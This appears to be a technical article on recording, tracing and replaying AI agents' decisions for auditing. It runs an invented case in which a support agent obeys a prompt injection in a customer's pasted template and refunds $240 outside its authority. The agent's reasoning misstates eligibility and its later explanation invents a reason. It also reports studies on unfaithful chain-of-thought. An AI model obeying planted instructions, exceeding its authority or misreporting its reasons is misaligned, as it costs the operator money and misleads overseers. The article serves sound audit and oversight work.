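# Reproducing and tracing the decisions of AI agents from recorded inputs and state

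## What an agent's decision consists of and what it means to reproduce it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text, chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task is done. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort financial alerts and edit code, and some of the agents' actions move money or delete files. When one of these actions turns out to be wrong, someone has to work out how the agent came to take it. An agent's decision is reproducible if someone can use records of the agent's inputs, state and actions to work out how it reached the decision and, in the strongest case, compute the decision again.

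Programmers have long had tools that record a program's execution and run it again exactly. Agents are harder to rerun exactly. According to *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), running an agent again seldom reproduces a failure because a language model can return different outputs for the same input, the agent's tools read data that has since changed, and a failure usually extends over several actions.

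### How an agent reaches a decision

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A small piece of code called the sampler then picks one token, the token is added to the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

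Under greedy decoding, the sampler always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws one at random. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes how this works. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose interval contains the number. If "all" covers 0 to 0.44 and "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, a draw of 0.60 gives "the". The same distribution and the same draw always give the same token, so the random part of sampling is a number that could be recorded.

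The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns the model's text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, tool descriptions and the message history into a request. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness makes the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. An agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times before it answers.

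One execution of an agent on one task is a run, and each model call, tool call, retrieval or memory access in it is a step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y], with aₖ drawn from π(· | sₖ).

Here sₖ is the exact state from which the agent decides (instructions, tool descriptions and full message history), π is the model and its sampler, aₖ is the action drawn, oₖ is the result the tool returns, and y is a score for the outcome. A decision is one of the actions aₖ. The trace is the ordered record of the steps, with their inputs, outputs and links.

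### A refund that should not have happened

Consider an invented case, adapted from one of Shah's. A customer writes to an online shop about a $240 order that is past the shop's 30-day return window. The customer has pasted in a complaint template from a website, and the template contains a planted instruction telling any AI that reads it to disregard the rules and refund in full. The run has five steps:

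1. The agent reads the ticket, planted instruction included.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It decides to refund: the model outputs a request to call the refund tool for $240.
4. The harness calls the refund tool and the money leaves.
5. The agent writes a polite confirmation.

Shah points out that the refund call only carries out what the agent decided one step earlier, so the decision that needs examining is the one made at step 3.

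The shop's engineer wants to know what to change, and whether that change would have stopped this refund. An auditor asks what exactly the agent received, which model and which version of the instructions were in use, and whether anyone could have altered the record since. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who asks a compliance officer which model processed a particular person's data on 15 March. The customer, from whom the shop now wants the money back, asks what part the AI played and on what grounds it acted. As Mahale notes, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since August 2026 entitled people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. A shop refund is not one of those decisions, but the customer is asking for the same kind of explanation.

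### What the decision depends on

An agent's decision depends first on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which stay fixed during a run. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes only the context and the network's activations. An operator who rents a model from a provider cannot inspect the weights, and the name in the request may refer to a different model from one month to the next. The auditing tool TRACE, which Hagar (2026) presents in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, logs both the model name requested and the name the provider reports.

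The context is everything the model receives at a step, and it may differ from what the operator thinks was sent. In Bolin's account, the operator's software submits a list of items, and OpenAI's server arranges them into the final prompt and controls the content of the system message. External tool servers can change the list of available tools during a conversation. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item the operator cannot read. In the refund case, the context at step 3 includes the shop's rules, the descriptions of the lookup and refund tools, the ticket with its template, and the order record.

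An agent's decision also depends on the sampling settings, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probability distribution over tokens, and on the random draws themselves. The software and hardware that run the model matter too, because small numerical differences can change which token is chosen even at temperature zero.

An agent's decision also depends on the harness's code, configuration and memory. Hagar tested the effect of memory alone by having six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, with the questions and search results held constant. When the harness supplied a short note that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A record of the refund that left out a remembered note such as "long-standing customer, be generous" could therefore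 be missing something that affected the decision.

The remaining inputs come from outside the harness: tool results, the clock, and the state of other people's systems. The order lookup returns whatever the shop's database held at that moment, and whether 30 days have passed depends on the date. Some inputs are easy to overlook, such as randomness in the environment itself. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for testing agents, and executed the agents' recorded code again with no new model calls. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Most of the mismatches first appeared in the expiry times of login tokens, which the simulated apps had drawn at random. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before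 every step, 68 runs matched.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts dependencies into three kinds by what a later investigator can do with them. The investigator can rerun those that are purely deterministic, like the harness code that adds up a refund. Others vary between runs but produce something that can be recorded, like the order record or the model's reply. The rest vary and leave no trace, like a clock reading that nobody logged, so no replay can recover them.

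### Two things called internal state

"Internal state" can mean the state of the harness, which includes message history, stored memories, program variables, files, and a count of remaining retries. Most agents keep these in different places. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which the prompt holds the goal, program code or the system message holds the rules, the agent framework tracks tool calls, and a database stores finished work. Someone has to save either this state or the starting point and every later input, so that the harness can rebuild it. The model's written reasoning is also part of this state because it goes back into the context for the next call. An operator may have that reasoning but be unable to read it. For example, Bolin shows the server returning reasoning items with encrypted content.

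The phrase can also mean the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while it processes the context. Serving software caches some of them, known as keys and values, from one token to the next. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, the running vector that the layers read and update for each token. The residual stream follows from the weights and the tokens, so the cache is not a private memory, though it can look like one. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six small models, of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Generating 30 tokens by greedy decoding gave identical results with the cache and with everything recomputed.

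A recorder can in principle leave out the activations, because anyone with the weights and the exact input can recompute them. For most commercial models, only the provider has the weights. Recomputing the activations exactly also requires doing the arithmetic in the same order, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum.

### Four meanings of reproducing a decision

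Reproducing an agent's decision can mean any of four things. "Replay" is the general word for the last three.

| | What runs again | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Nothing | A trace linking inputs to the decision, with the configuration | What happened, and from what inputs? |
| Playback | The harness | The harness code, its starting state, and every recorded model and tool response | Do the recorded responses lead through this code to the recorded outcome? |
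| Re-execution | The model, with tool results held at their recorded values | The weights, exact contexts, sampling settings and draws, and the same software and hardware | Does this model turn this input into this output? |
| Live rerun | Model, harness and tools | The task and a working agent, with the environment reset if tools can change it | What does the agent do with this task now? |

Reconstruction is enough for much of what the auditor wants. It can show that the template was in the context at step 3, that the lookup returned an order past its return window, and which instructions were in force. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) argues that tracing how a result came about does not require repeating every model execution exactly. But reconstruction does not establish what caused the decision. The presence of the planted instruction does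 not prove that it produced the refund, since the model might have refunded a polite request anyway. The investigator cannot settle the matter by asking the agent, because its account of its own reasons is unreliable evidence.

During playback, the harness runs again and receives a stored reply wherever it would have called the model or a tool. Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, matches replies by position, so the third time the harness calls a given tool, it gets that tool's third recorded result. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states that playback is sound when the harness behaves deterministically once it has the recorded values, and when any outside state that matters has been reset, isolated or restored. The model need not be deterministic, because playback uses its stored replies.

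Successful playback is not evidence that the model would make the same decision again. Treat the harness as a function H that takes the starting state s₀, the model's outputs a₁, …, aₙ and the tools' results o₁, …, oₙ, and returns an outcome. Playback computes H(s₀; a₁, …, aₙ; o₁, …, oₙ) from the recorded values, without using the distribution π from which the model's outputs were drawn. Suppose the model, given the context at step 3, outputs a refund request 30 percent of the time, and did so in the recorded run. A hundred playbacks of that run would give a hundred refunds, while a hundred fresh draws from the same context would give about thirty. The playbacks would be the same if the rate were 1 percent or 99 percent.

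Chawla and Koul replayed their six recorded incidents 20 times, with identical results and no model calls. Deterministic stand-ins had replaced the model from the beginning, so, as they acknowledge, the result validates only the replay mechanism. Nakajima likewise attributes determinism to reprocessing an existing log, not to running the agent. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for restricting what tool-using agents may do, makes the same distinction in its reporting. Its replay takes stored model outputs as inputs, and a separate mode that calls the model again counts as a non-deterministic replication.

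Playback is still useful to the engineer. A playback that differs from the record is a sign that the harness code has changed or that the recorder missed an input. The engineer can also add a new spending limit to the refund tool, run the tool in a sandbox on the recorded request for $240, and see whether the limit holds. This tests the shop's code against a real incident, regardless of what the model might do next time.

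Re-execution runs the model again. If the recomputed output at step 3 matches the recorded one, the investigator has good evidence that this model, with this context and these draws, produced the refund request. Someone with the weights can also compute the probability of each emitted token, which playback cannot provide. However, Mahale holds that the result is valid only within one fixed combination of software and hardware. Shah found that a local model serving one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly. For hosted models, Shah reports only how often the replayed actions match.

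A mismatch can also leave the replay with no recorded reply to give the model, for example when the model asked for a refund in the original run but asks for the returns policy in the replay. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) warns that a stored list of responses is insufficient once the agent asks different questions, and that the experimenter needs a rule for unmatched calls. Checking each model call separately against its own recorded context avoids the problem, because no call depends on the recomputed output of an earlier one.

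A live rerun needs the least preparation but reveals the least about the original event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls it "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Luan and colleagues measured the difference on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems doing web tasks, with the model at temperature zero. Complete reruns showed the same failure 67.97 percent of the time, so nearly a third did not, although nobody had repaired anything. The figure rose to 80.78 percent when the researchers replayed the recorded beginning of each run and ran only the rest live. An engineer who resubmits the refund ticket once and sees the agent refuse has therefore learned very little about whether the fault is still there. Many reruns would instead give an estimate of how often the agent refunds such tickets today, which is often useful to know.

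An engineer reproducing an agent's decision must define what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, three times on each of 50 synthetic data-handling cases. The decision was the same across all three runs in 84 percent of the cases, but the order of tool calls was the same in only 26 percent. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool that alerts a human.

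## What has to be recorded

An operator has to choose what to record before knowing which run will go wrong, because data not saved during the run is usually gone by the time a customer complains. A decision record consists of the part of a trace that, with configuration and state, accounts for one decision. Its designer decides where to capture the data, what to count as one step, whether to save whole states or only changes, and how to link each step to the earlier outputs it used.

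### Where to capture, and what counts as a step

The harness is usually the best place to record data. Every context and tool result passes through it, so code there can record what happened without relying on the model's description. The harness also has information that never reaches the model's server, such as which stored notes it searched and whether a call is a retry.

A gateway between the harness and the model can record the calls instead. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) used one to collect realistic traffic for testing model servers. The gateway saved every model call in full, and the team released 10,056 agent sessions containing 241,674 calls. A gateway works with any harness, but it does not capture how the calls depend on each other, so the team's replay software has to infer this. If a request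 contains a message that matches an earlier call's output, the software links the two. Otherwise it links the request to the nearest earlier call that had already finished. This is good enough for load testing, but in a dispute about a refund, a guess based on timing would be weak evidence that the model had seen a particular document.

Capturing at the harness also leaves a gap when the provider's server arranges the final prompt, as in Bolin's account of OpenAI's coding agent, because the harness has only what it submitted. The record can also be split across several logs when multiple agents work on one request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents for monitoring IT equipment. Each agent writes its own log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow one request. Passing a shared trace identifier with every message between agents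 would make this simpler.

There is no agreed definition of a step. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) calls the unit of observation for agents undefined: a single model call is too small, a full run takes a lot of resources to record, and a distribution over runs needs more runs than production supplies. Monitoring tools deal with this by recording small, nested units called spans, each with a start time, an end time and a parent. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), model calls, tool calls, memory operations, safety checks and hand-offs between agents each have a span. A typical run had tens to a few hundred spans, and one representative run had 64. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, also gives every retry and routing decision a span.

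A sensible rule for reproducing decisions is to record a separate step wherever a result could have come out differently and something later used it. In the refund case, this separates the model's request for $240 (step 3) from the payment (step 4). If the log held a single event, "agent issued refund", the engineer could not tell whether the model had asked for $240 or a bug in the harness had changed the amount.

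### Snapshots, change logs and links

The harness can save a full snapshot before every model call, or save the starting state and then only what changed. Snapshots let an investigator read exactly what the model received at any step, but the harness saves the early messages again each time. If the context grew evenly from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens over 20 steps, the harness would store 600,000 tokens with snapshots and 50,000 by saving only the starting state and the additions.

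Rebuilding a context from a change log requires the exact code that assembled it, including the code that trims and summarises long histories. One missing event makes every later context wrong. A reasonable compromise is to store each distinct message once. For every model call, the record then includes an ordered list of the messages used and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the full text) of what the harness sent. This keeps the record small and lets an investigator check that the rebuilt context matches the original.

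With either method, the recorder should only add to the record. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping an unchangeable source record and building summaries from it, because material removed by an in-place rewrite cannot be recovered. The recorder should also save the model's written reasoning as it appears. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that snapshots of an agent's state are not in general enough to rebuild its reasoning faithfully.

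A span's parent shows which larger piece of work the span belongs to, but not which data the span used. In the refund case, the order lookup and the model call at step 3 have the same parent, and the timestamps show that the lookup came first, but neither fact shows that the lookup's result was in the model's context. Showing that requires a separate link from the model call to the lookup's output.

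*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show the value of linking each order to the beliefs behind it, and each belief to its source. On Day 1 a trading agent reads a tampered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys shares on Days 3 and 5 and trades a bond on Day 4. On Day 9 a loss prompts a review. With these links, a reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline and then forward to both share purchases. The bond trade would look equally suspect if the reviewer had only timestamps.

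Links to memory need particular care because an error in memory may cause a failure many steps later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an outdated memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. A link to a stored note should therefore include the note's version and write time.

### Mahale's twelve requirements

Mahale gives the most detailed specification of what an agent's record must contain, working back from the calculations that show which step caused an outcome to the data each calculation needs. An auditor can check the requirements using only the record.

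| Requirement | What the operator records | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Identity and order | Run identifier, step number, and the step whose output this one used | Ordering the steps and holding everything before a chosen step fixed | Data format only |
| R2. Step type | Model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch | Choosing a test that is valid for that kind of step | Data format only |
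| R3. Content | Inputs and outputs of every step, or a hash with the content still retrievable | Substituting a different output; detecting later edits | Grows with volume |
| R4. Outcome rule | A versioned scoring rule that contains no model call | Measuring a change in outcome without a model judge's own variation | Data format only |
| R5. Keyed randomness | The key from which each random draw derives | Changing one step while later steps keep their original draws | Free at design time, impossible to add later |
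| R6. Token probabilities | The distribution the sampler drew from, or a sufficient summary | Keeping a changed run as close as possible to the original | The most expensive |
| R7. Serving stack | Model version, numerical precision, software versions, accelerator, and whether serving is batch-invariant | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the machines | Data format only |
| R8. Tool safety class | Whether each tool is pure, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe | Refusing to repeat a dangerous call during replay | Data format only |
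| R9. Outside state | What each tool read, and when | Testing the decision against the world as it was | Grows with volume |
| R10. Retention | The run's record for as long as the system's documentation | Investigating late complaints | Policy |
| R11. Coverage across organisations | The whole run in one party's hands, or a shared identifier in every party's records | Reassembling a run that crosses several companies | Policy, and no provider can do it alone |
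| R12. Signed effects | Each calculated effect with its sign, and how often a derived ratio was undefined | Checking a summary of what caused the outcome | Data format only |

Mahale groups the requirements into four cumulative levels. L0 is the technical documentation companies file today, plus whatever logging they choose. L1 requires R1 to R4, which let an investigator recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order. L2 adds R5 to R9, so the investigator can also change one step and replay the rest under the original randomness. L3 adds R10 to R12, so that the findings hold up when someone disputes them. Mahale considers the step from L1 to L2 the most important, because no one can determine which component caused the outcome before L2.

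R5 is the requirement to adopt first. An ordinary random-number generator advances with every draw, so the numbers it supplies at step 4 depend on how many tokens the model produced at step 3. If an investigator changes step 3 and the new output is longer, every later step receives different random numbers, and a step that had no effect can look as important as the decisive one. Mahale's remedy is to compute the random numbers from a key made up of the run identifier, the step number and the replicate number (which attempt at the replay this is). Step 4 then receives the same random numbers whatever happened at step 3.

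Saving the random numbers themselves would be enough to re-execute the original run, and would take about 80 kB for 20,000 output tokens at 4 bytes each. However, a changed run may produce more tokens at a step than the original did and use up the saved numbers, whereas a key can generate as many as the step needs. An operator cannot add a key after the run. Operators who rent a model usually cannot control the sampler, so in practice R5 is for those who run their own models or can persuade a provider to support it.

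R6 takes a lot of resources but is less critical. Mahale notes that an operator who drops it can still look for causes, with wider margins of error. R8 takes almost no effort and prevents an obvious accident. The shop would class its order lookup as pure and its refund tool as unsafe, and the replay software would then block a second $240 payment to the customer while the engineer investigates. The software should record that it skipped the call, because a result based on a skipped call differs from one based on a real call. R4 suits the refund better than it suits an agent that writes reports, because a fixed rule can check an order date but can seldom judge the quality of a report.

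Two things are missing from the list. R7 covers the software that serves the model but not the harness's code version, which playback requires. None of the twelve covers human approval, although an auditor of the refund would want to know at once whether an employee had signed it off. Mahale acknowledges that no provider has tried to conform to the specification, that the cost estimates come from reasoning and not measurement, and that nobody has evaluated the specification on a live deployment.

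### Human approval and authority

Ren and colleagues propose a simpler test: can a reviewer reconstruct a single decision from the records alone? When they apply it to research on trading agents, they look for five elements:

- time-stamped inputs
- the agent's reasoning
- a link from each order to the intent behind it
- the model version and configuration
- any human intervention

They found no study that records all five items, and the closest studies record three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money, recorded inputs, reasoning and the link from each order to the intent behind it. A design called Authority-Inference Separation recorded the order links, the human approvals and the version of the policy in force, but not the reasoning. Studies most often recorded reasoning text and time-stamped inputs, while human intervention and why an agent placed an order were among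 the items recorded least often.

This finding covers only published research, and trading firms may record more than academics do. The survey's coding is also provisional, and some studies were available only as abstracts or summaries. Still, the pattern is plausible, since the model already produces reasoning text as part of its output, while someone has to build a system to capture approvals. The five elements are also a lower standard than Mahale's L2, because a record could contain all five and still lack the random draws and the serving stack, which are needed to re-execute the decision exactly.

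*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats authority as central to what must be recorded. It describes two purchasing runs that a log of final outputs would not distinguish, because both end in "APPROVE". In one, the agent reads a current supplier alert, applies the valid policy, gets a successful budget check and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out and an informal override leads to the same answer.

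Their remedy is a decision graph, in which the nodes are things like evidence, policies, tool calls, people and grants of authority, and typed links such as "uses" and "authorizes" connect them. An agent's recommendation and the commitment that puts it into effect are always separate nodes. In the refund case, step 3 is the recommendation and step 4 the commitment, and the graph must show what authorised the move from one to the other. Pang and colleagues call a commitment reconstructable if three conditions hold:

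1. Software can follow links back from the commitment to every required kind of node: the object of the decision, evidence, a rule or other knowledge, an agent or tool call, an authorised actor and a grant of authority.
2. The graph contains the outcome or marks it as pending.
3. Every constraint on timing, versions and applicability is satisfied.

Applicability differs from validity. The shop's rule that lets the agent refund customers may be the current version and still not cover an order past its return window. Under a literal reading of this definition, the $240 refund fails the check even if the record is complete, because no applicable grant of authority covers it. However, Pang and colleagues distinguish a capture failure, where something is missing from the graph, from a mechanism failure, where the recorded decision broke a rule. An investigator should find out which of the two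 made the check fail before concluding that the record is defective.

One of their experiments shows why a well-linked graph is not enough. They created 300 test scenarios from 30 cases in a public log of business processes. In 90 of these scenarios, a reviewer without more information should have answered "unresolved". A detector that had only the graph recognised none of the 90. Adding the recorded replay conditions, such as tool states and configuration, raised this to 60, and adding verification results as well raised it to all 90. In a separate test, the graph-only detector classified as harmless all 40 tool timeouts that were missing from the graph. These results support R9, although the researchers constructed the scenarios themselves and had to add model prompts and grants of authority, which the public logs did not contain.

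### What OpenTelemetry captures

Most companies will not design a format from scratch. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for naming the data from generative AI systems. These conventions have the status "Development", so they may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release as of 21 August. Their coverage has been growing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists tool-call details among the additions in version 1.38, a span for retrieval in 1.40 and one for whole workflows in 1.41.

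OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields for every model call, the kind of operation and the provider's name. Software should add the requested model and the random seed where they are available, and the conventions recommend recording the temperature, token counts and the name of the model that responded. The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are all opt-in, because messages often contain personal data and tool definitions can be large. Software may also shorten the messages it records.

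With the default settings, the shop's record of the model call at step 3 would contain the model's name, the temperature and the number of tokens, but not the ticket or the request for $240. L1 includes the content of every step, so a system that follows these defaults does not deliver L1, although Mahale believes that most monitoring systems already do.

An operator who turns on the optional fields records much more. Gretz and colleagues store each call in this format with its complete messages, tool definitions and settings, so they can send the same requests again. They found that the other public trace formats they compared did not keep enough content for this. Even with every option on, the conventions define no model-call fields for token probabilities, a randomness key or the serving hardware and software, so the operator has to add custom fields for R5, R6 and most of R7. The seed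 field is a weak substitute for a key, since its description says only that equal seeds make equal results "more likely".

Recording retrieved documents is also opt-in, and the conventions recommend only an identifier and a relevance score for each one. If an employee edits the returns policy the week after a refund, an auditor who follows the identifier in the refund's record will find the new text instead of the version the agent retrieved.

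*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) points out that telemetry conventions standardise how software captures and exchanges data but do not determine whether a trace contains the links that a particular diagnosis needs. Ren and colleagues report that data that follows current conventions is far better for detecting a failure than for finding where it began.

### How much storage a run needs

An agent run might make 20 model calls, each with a context of 30,000 tokens, and produce 20,000 output tokens in all. Twenty calls is realistic because the sessions that Gretz and colleagues released average 24.

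- **Contexts:** 20 × 30,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 2.4 MB
- **Top 20 token probabilities:** 20,000 tokens × 20 candidates × 6 bytes = 2.4 MB
- **Full distributions:** 20,000 tokens × 150,000 candidates × 2 bytes = 6 GB

An average token in English text is about 4 bytes long. Recording the top 20 candidates takes 4 bytes per candidate to identify the token and 2 for its probability. Recording the full distribution requires a probability for every token in a vocabulary of 150,000, but no identifiers, because the probabilities are stored in a fixed order.

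A company with a million such runs a year would store 2.4 TB of contexts as full snapshots, another 2.4 TB for the top 20 probabilities, and 6 petabytes for full distributions. Most businesses could afford the first two but not the full distributions, which are usually unnecessary anyway. If the sampler chooses only among the 20 most probable tokens, as is common, those 20 probabilities are the whole distribution. Otherwise the operator should also save the probability of the chosen token, in case it was not among the 20. Anyone with the weights and the original software and hardware can also recompute full distributions from the saved contexts. An operator who rents the model can save only the probabilities that the provider returns.

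### The record of the refund decision

The table shows what the shop's record of step 3 could look like if the shop ran its own model. The details are invented. The last column gives the requirement each entry meets. Entries with no requirement listed come from the gaps described above.

| Entry | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and type | Run 8814, step 3, model call, first attempt | R1, R2 |
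| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | R9 |
| Outputs used | Step 1 (ticket, with the pasted template); step 2 (order record, read at 14:03:19) | R1, R9 |
| Full input | Instructions version 12, descriptions of the lookup and refund tools, ticket, order record; complete text and hash | R3 |
| Remembered notes in the input | None | R3 |
| Model requested and model reported | "support-model"; "support-model, build of 2 October" | R7 |
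| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top 20 tokens only, key (8814, 3, 0) | R5 |
| Serving stack | Server software version, 8-bit weights, accelerator type, not batch-invariant | R7 |
| Harness | Code version 5.3.1 | none |
| Output | Reasoning text; request to call the refund tool with order A-1193 and amount $240.00 | R3 |
| Token probabilities | Top 20 for each token; the token that began the refund call had 0.30 | R6 |
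| Authority | Agent may refund up to $300 within 30 days of delivery; no human approval requested | none |
| Used by | Step 4, refund tool, class "unsafe", payment reference 8814-4 | R1, R8 |
| Outcome rule | Version 3: wrong if the order is past its window and no manager approved; result "wrong" | R4 |

The order record from step 2 shows a delivery 47 days earlier, so the auditor can see that the agent had the correct date and acted outside its authority. The engineer can see that the planted instruction was in the input and that the model was less than 50% likely to begin the refund call. It is not yet known whether the instruction caused the refund, but the record contains what is needed to test that.

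If the shop rented its model, it could not fill in the key or most of the serving stack. It should write "not available" in those entries, because a blank could also mean that the recorder had failed. Likewise, if there were no remembered notes, it should write "none", because a blank would not rule out that notes influenced the decision.

### Common omissions

If the harness keeps the message history as a single list in memory, changes it during the run and saves it only at the end, the record can omit what the model received at earlier steps, and this may go unnoticed until somebody needs the record. For example, the harness may have replaced the ticket with a summary such as "customer requests refund, cites complaint template", which leaves out the planted instruction. An engineer who re-executes step 3 from this record will probably see the model refuse the refund, and may wrongly blame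 randomness. Saving each context before the model call prevents this.

Truncation and redaction can also make the record differ from what the model read. If the recorder keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each message and the planted instruction comes later in the ticket, the record will not include it. *EffGen* sensibly removes passwords and access keys from its logs, but the logged text then no longer exactly matches the model's input. A recorder that cuts or removes anything should mark where it did so, so that an investigator knows the input is incomplete.

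The log has to include the arguments passed between the model and the tool. If the log for a $240 refund contains only "refund tool called, success", it is enough for counting refunds, but it does not show whether the model or the harness supplied the amount, or whether the order number was right. Playback would not reveal a changed amount either, because software that matches replies by position would return the stored success even if the harness now requested $420.

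A record can easily lose retries if each attempt overwrites the one before. Suppose the refund tool times out after a $240 payment has gone through, and the harness calls it again. The customer receives $480, but the record shows one successful call for $240. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares the record with the bank statement. Jarmak recommends saving the intended action and an identifier for it before making the call, then using the same identifier for the retry. The payment system can then recognise the repeat, and the record includes the attempt whose result never arrived.

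Not knowing the model version matters most when an engineer tries to reproduce a decision weeks later. If the record contains only the model name from the request, the engineer cannot tell whether a different output comes from a new model under that name, from sampling, or from an error in the record. Also saving the model name that the provider reports narrows down the possible causes.

An operator can find many of these problems before an incident by rebuilding one model request from the record of an ordinary run the previous day and comparing its hash with the one the harness saved when it sent the original.

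## The record of a decision and the agent's own explanation of it

An agent's explanations of its decisions, whether written before or after it acts, can be useful, but they cannot replace the harness's record because they come from the model whose behaviour is in question. An engineer who asks the agent why it refunded $240 would get an answer in seconds, and it would be much easier to read than a list of entries with hashes and version numbers. Agents also write out reasoning before they act, and some operators read that instead of the trace.

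### Three kinds of evidence about a decision

An agent has structural traceability when its execution records the links from inputs through steps to a decision, and someone can check those links without relying on the agent's own explanation. Reasoning text, often called the chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts. A post hoc explanation is an account the agent gives after the decision, either in its closing message or in reply to a question.

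| Evidence | Who produces it | What could make it false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded links | The harness, a gateway or a tool's server, during the run | A fault in the recorder, a missing event, or someone altering the record or a tool's output | Compare hashes, and compare the entries with records that another party holds |
| Reasoning text | The model, before the action | The model leaves out something that influenced it, or writes reasons that played no part | Compare it with the recorded inputs, then change an input and see whether the action changes |
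| Post hoc explanation | The model, after the action | The same faults, and the model may also misreport what it did | Compare each statement with the recorded inputs and actions |

In the refund case, the recorded links show that the planted instruction and the order record were both in the context at step 3, but not whether either had any effect. If the harness had dropped the order record while trimming the context and the recorder had listed it anyway, the link to that record would be false, and the saved hash would reveal the error.

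Suppose the reasoning text at step 3 reads: "The customer is unhappy and wants a full refund. The order is eligible. I will refund $240." The model wrote this text before the refund request, and the text was part of the input from which it produced the request. The engineer can see from the order record and the shop's rules that the second sentence is wrong. The reasoning does not mention the template, but the template may still have had an effect.

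The next day the engineer asks the agent why it made the refund, and it answers that it made an exception for a long-standing customer. Nothing the model received at step 3 supports that reason. The record lists no remembered notes, and neither the ticket nor the order record mentions the customer's history. The model generated its answer from a new context, which contained the earlier conversation and the engineer's question, so the answer need not match the computation at step 3. The agent might have given the true reason, but the engineer could not have known that from the answer alone.

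### What reasoning text leaves out

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They cannot read that process directly, so they compare a model's answers to a question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, as did Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both groups found that models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

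Those experiments tested models that are now old, and they put the hint in the user's message. An agent reads much of its text from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a cue comes from the user or from a tool. They built 5,000 prompts containing a cue about a user's preferences, such as political leaning or level of expertise, and 100 controls without one. The cue appeared in identical words in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers counted an answer only if the same model had not taken a firm position when asked the same question without the cue.

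Their main measure is the verbalized commitment rate, VCR. It is the share of preference-following answers in which the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer:

VCR = (answers that follow the preference, with the decision stated in the reasoning) / (all answers that follow the preference).

If CFR is the share of all counted answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then CFR × (1 − VCR) is the share of all counted answers that follow the preference without stating the decision in their reasoning. For example, if CFR is 50 percent and VCR is 40 percent, that share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent.

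All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference. Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in one of these, Qwen 3.5, this was mostly because the reasoning became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had mixed effects.

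Gema and colleagues used AI judges to score the reasoning. A second judge gave every model a higher rate but reproduced the main findings, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size. The cues were also preferences, not commands, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. The result is still relevant to the refund because, if the harness fetches tickets with a tool, the planted instruction reached the model in a tool result, where the model's reasoning is less likely to mention it.

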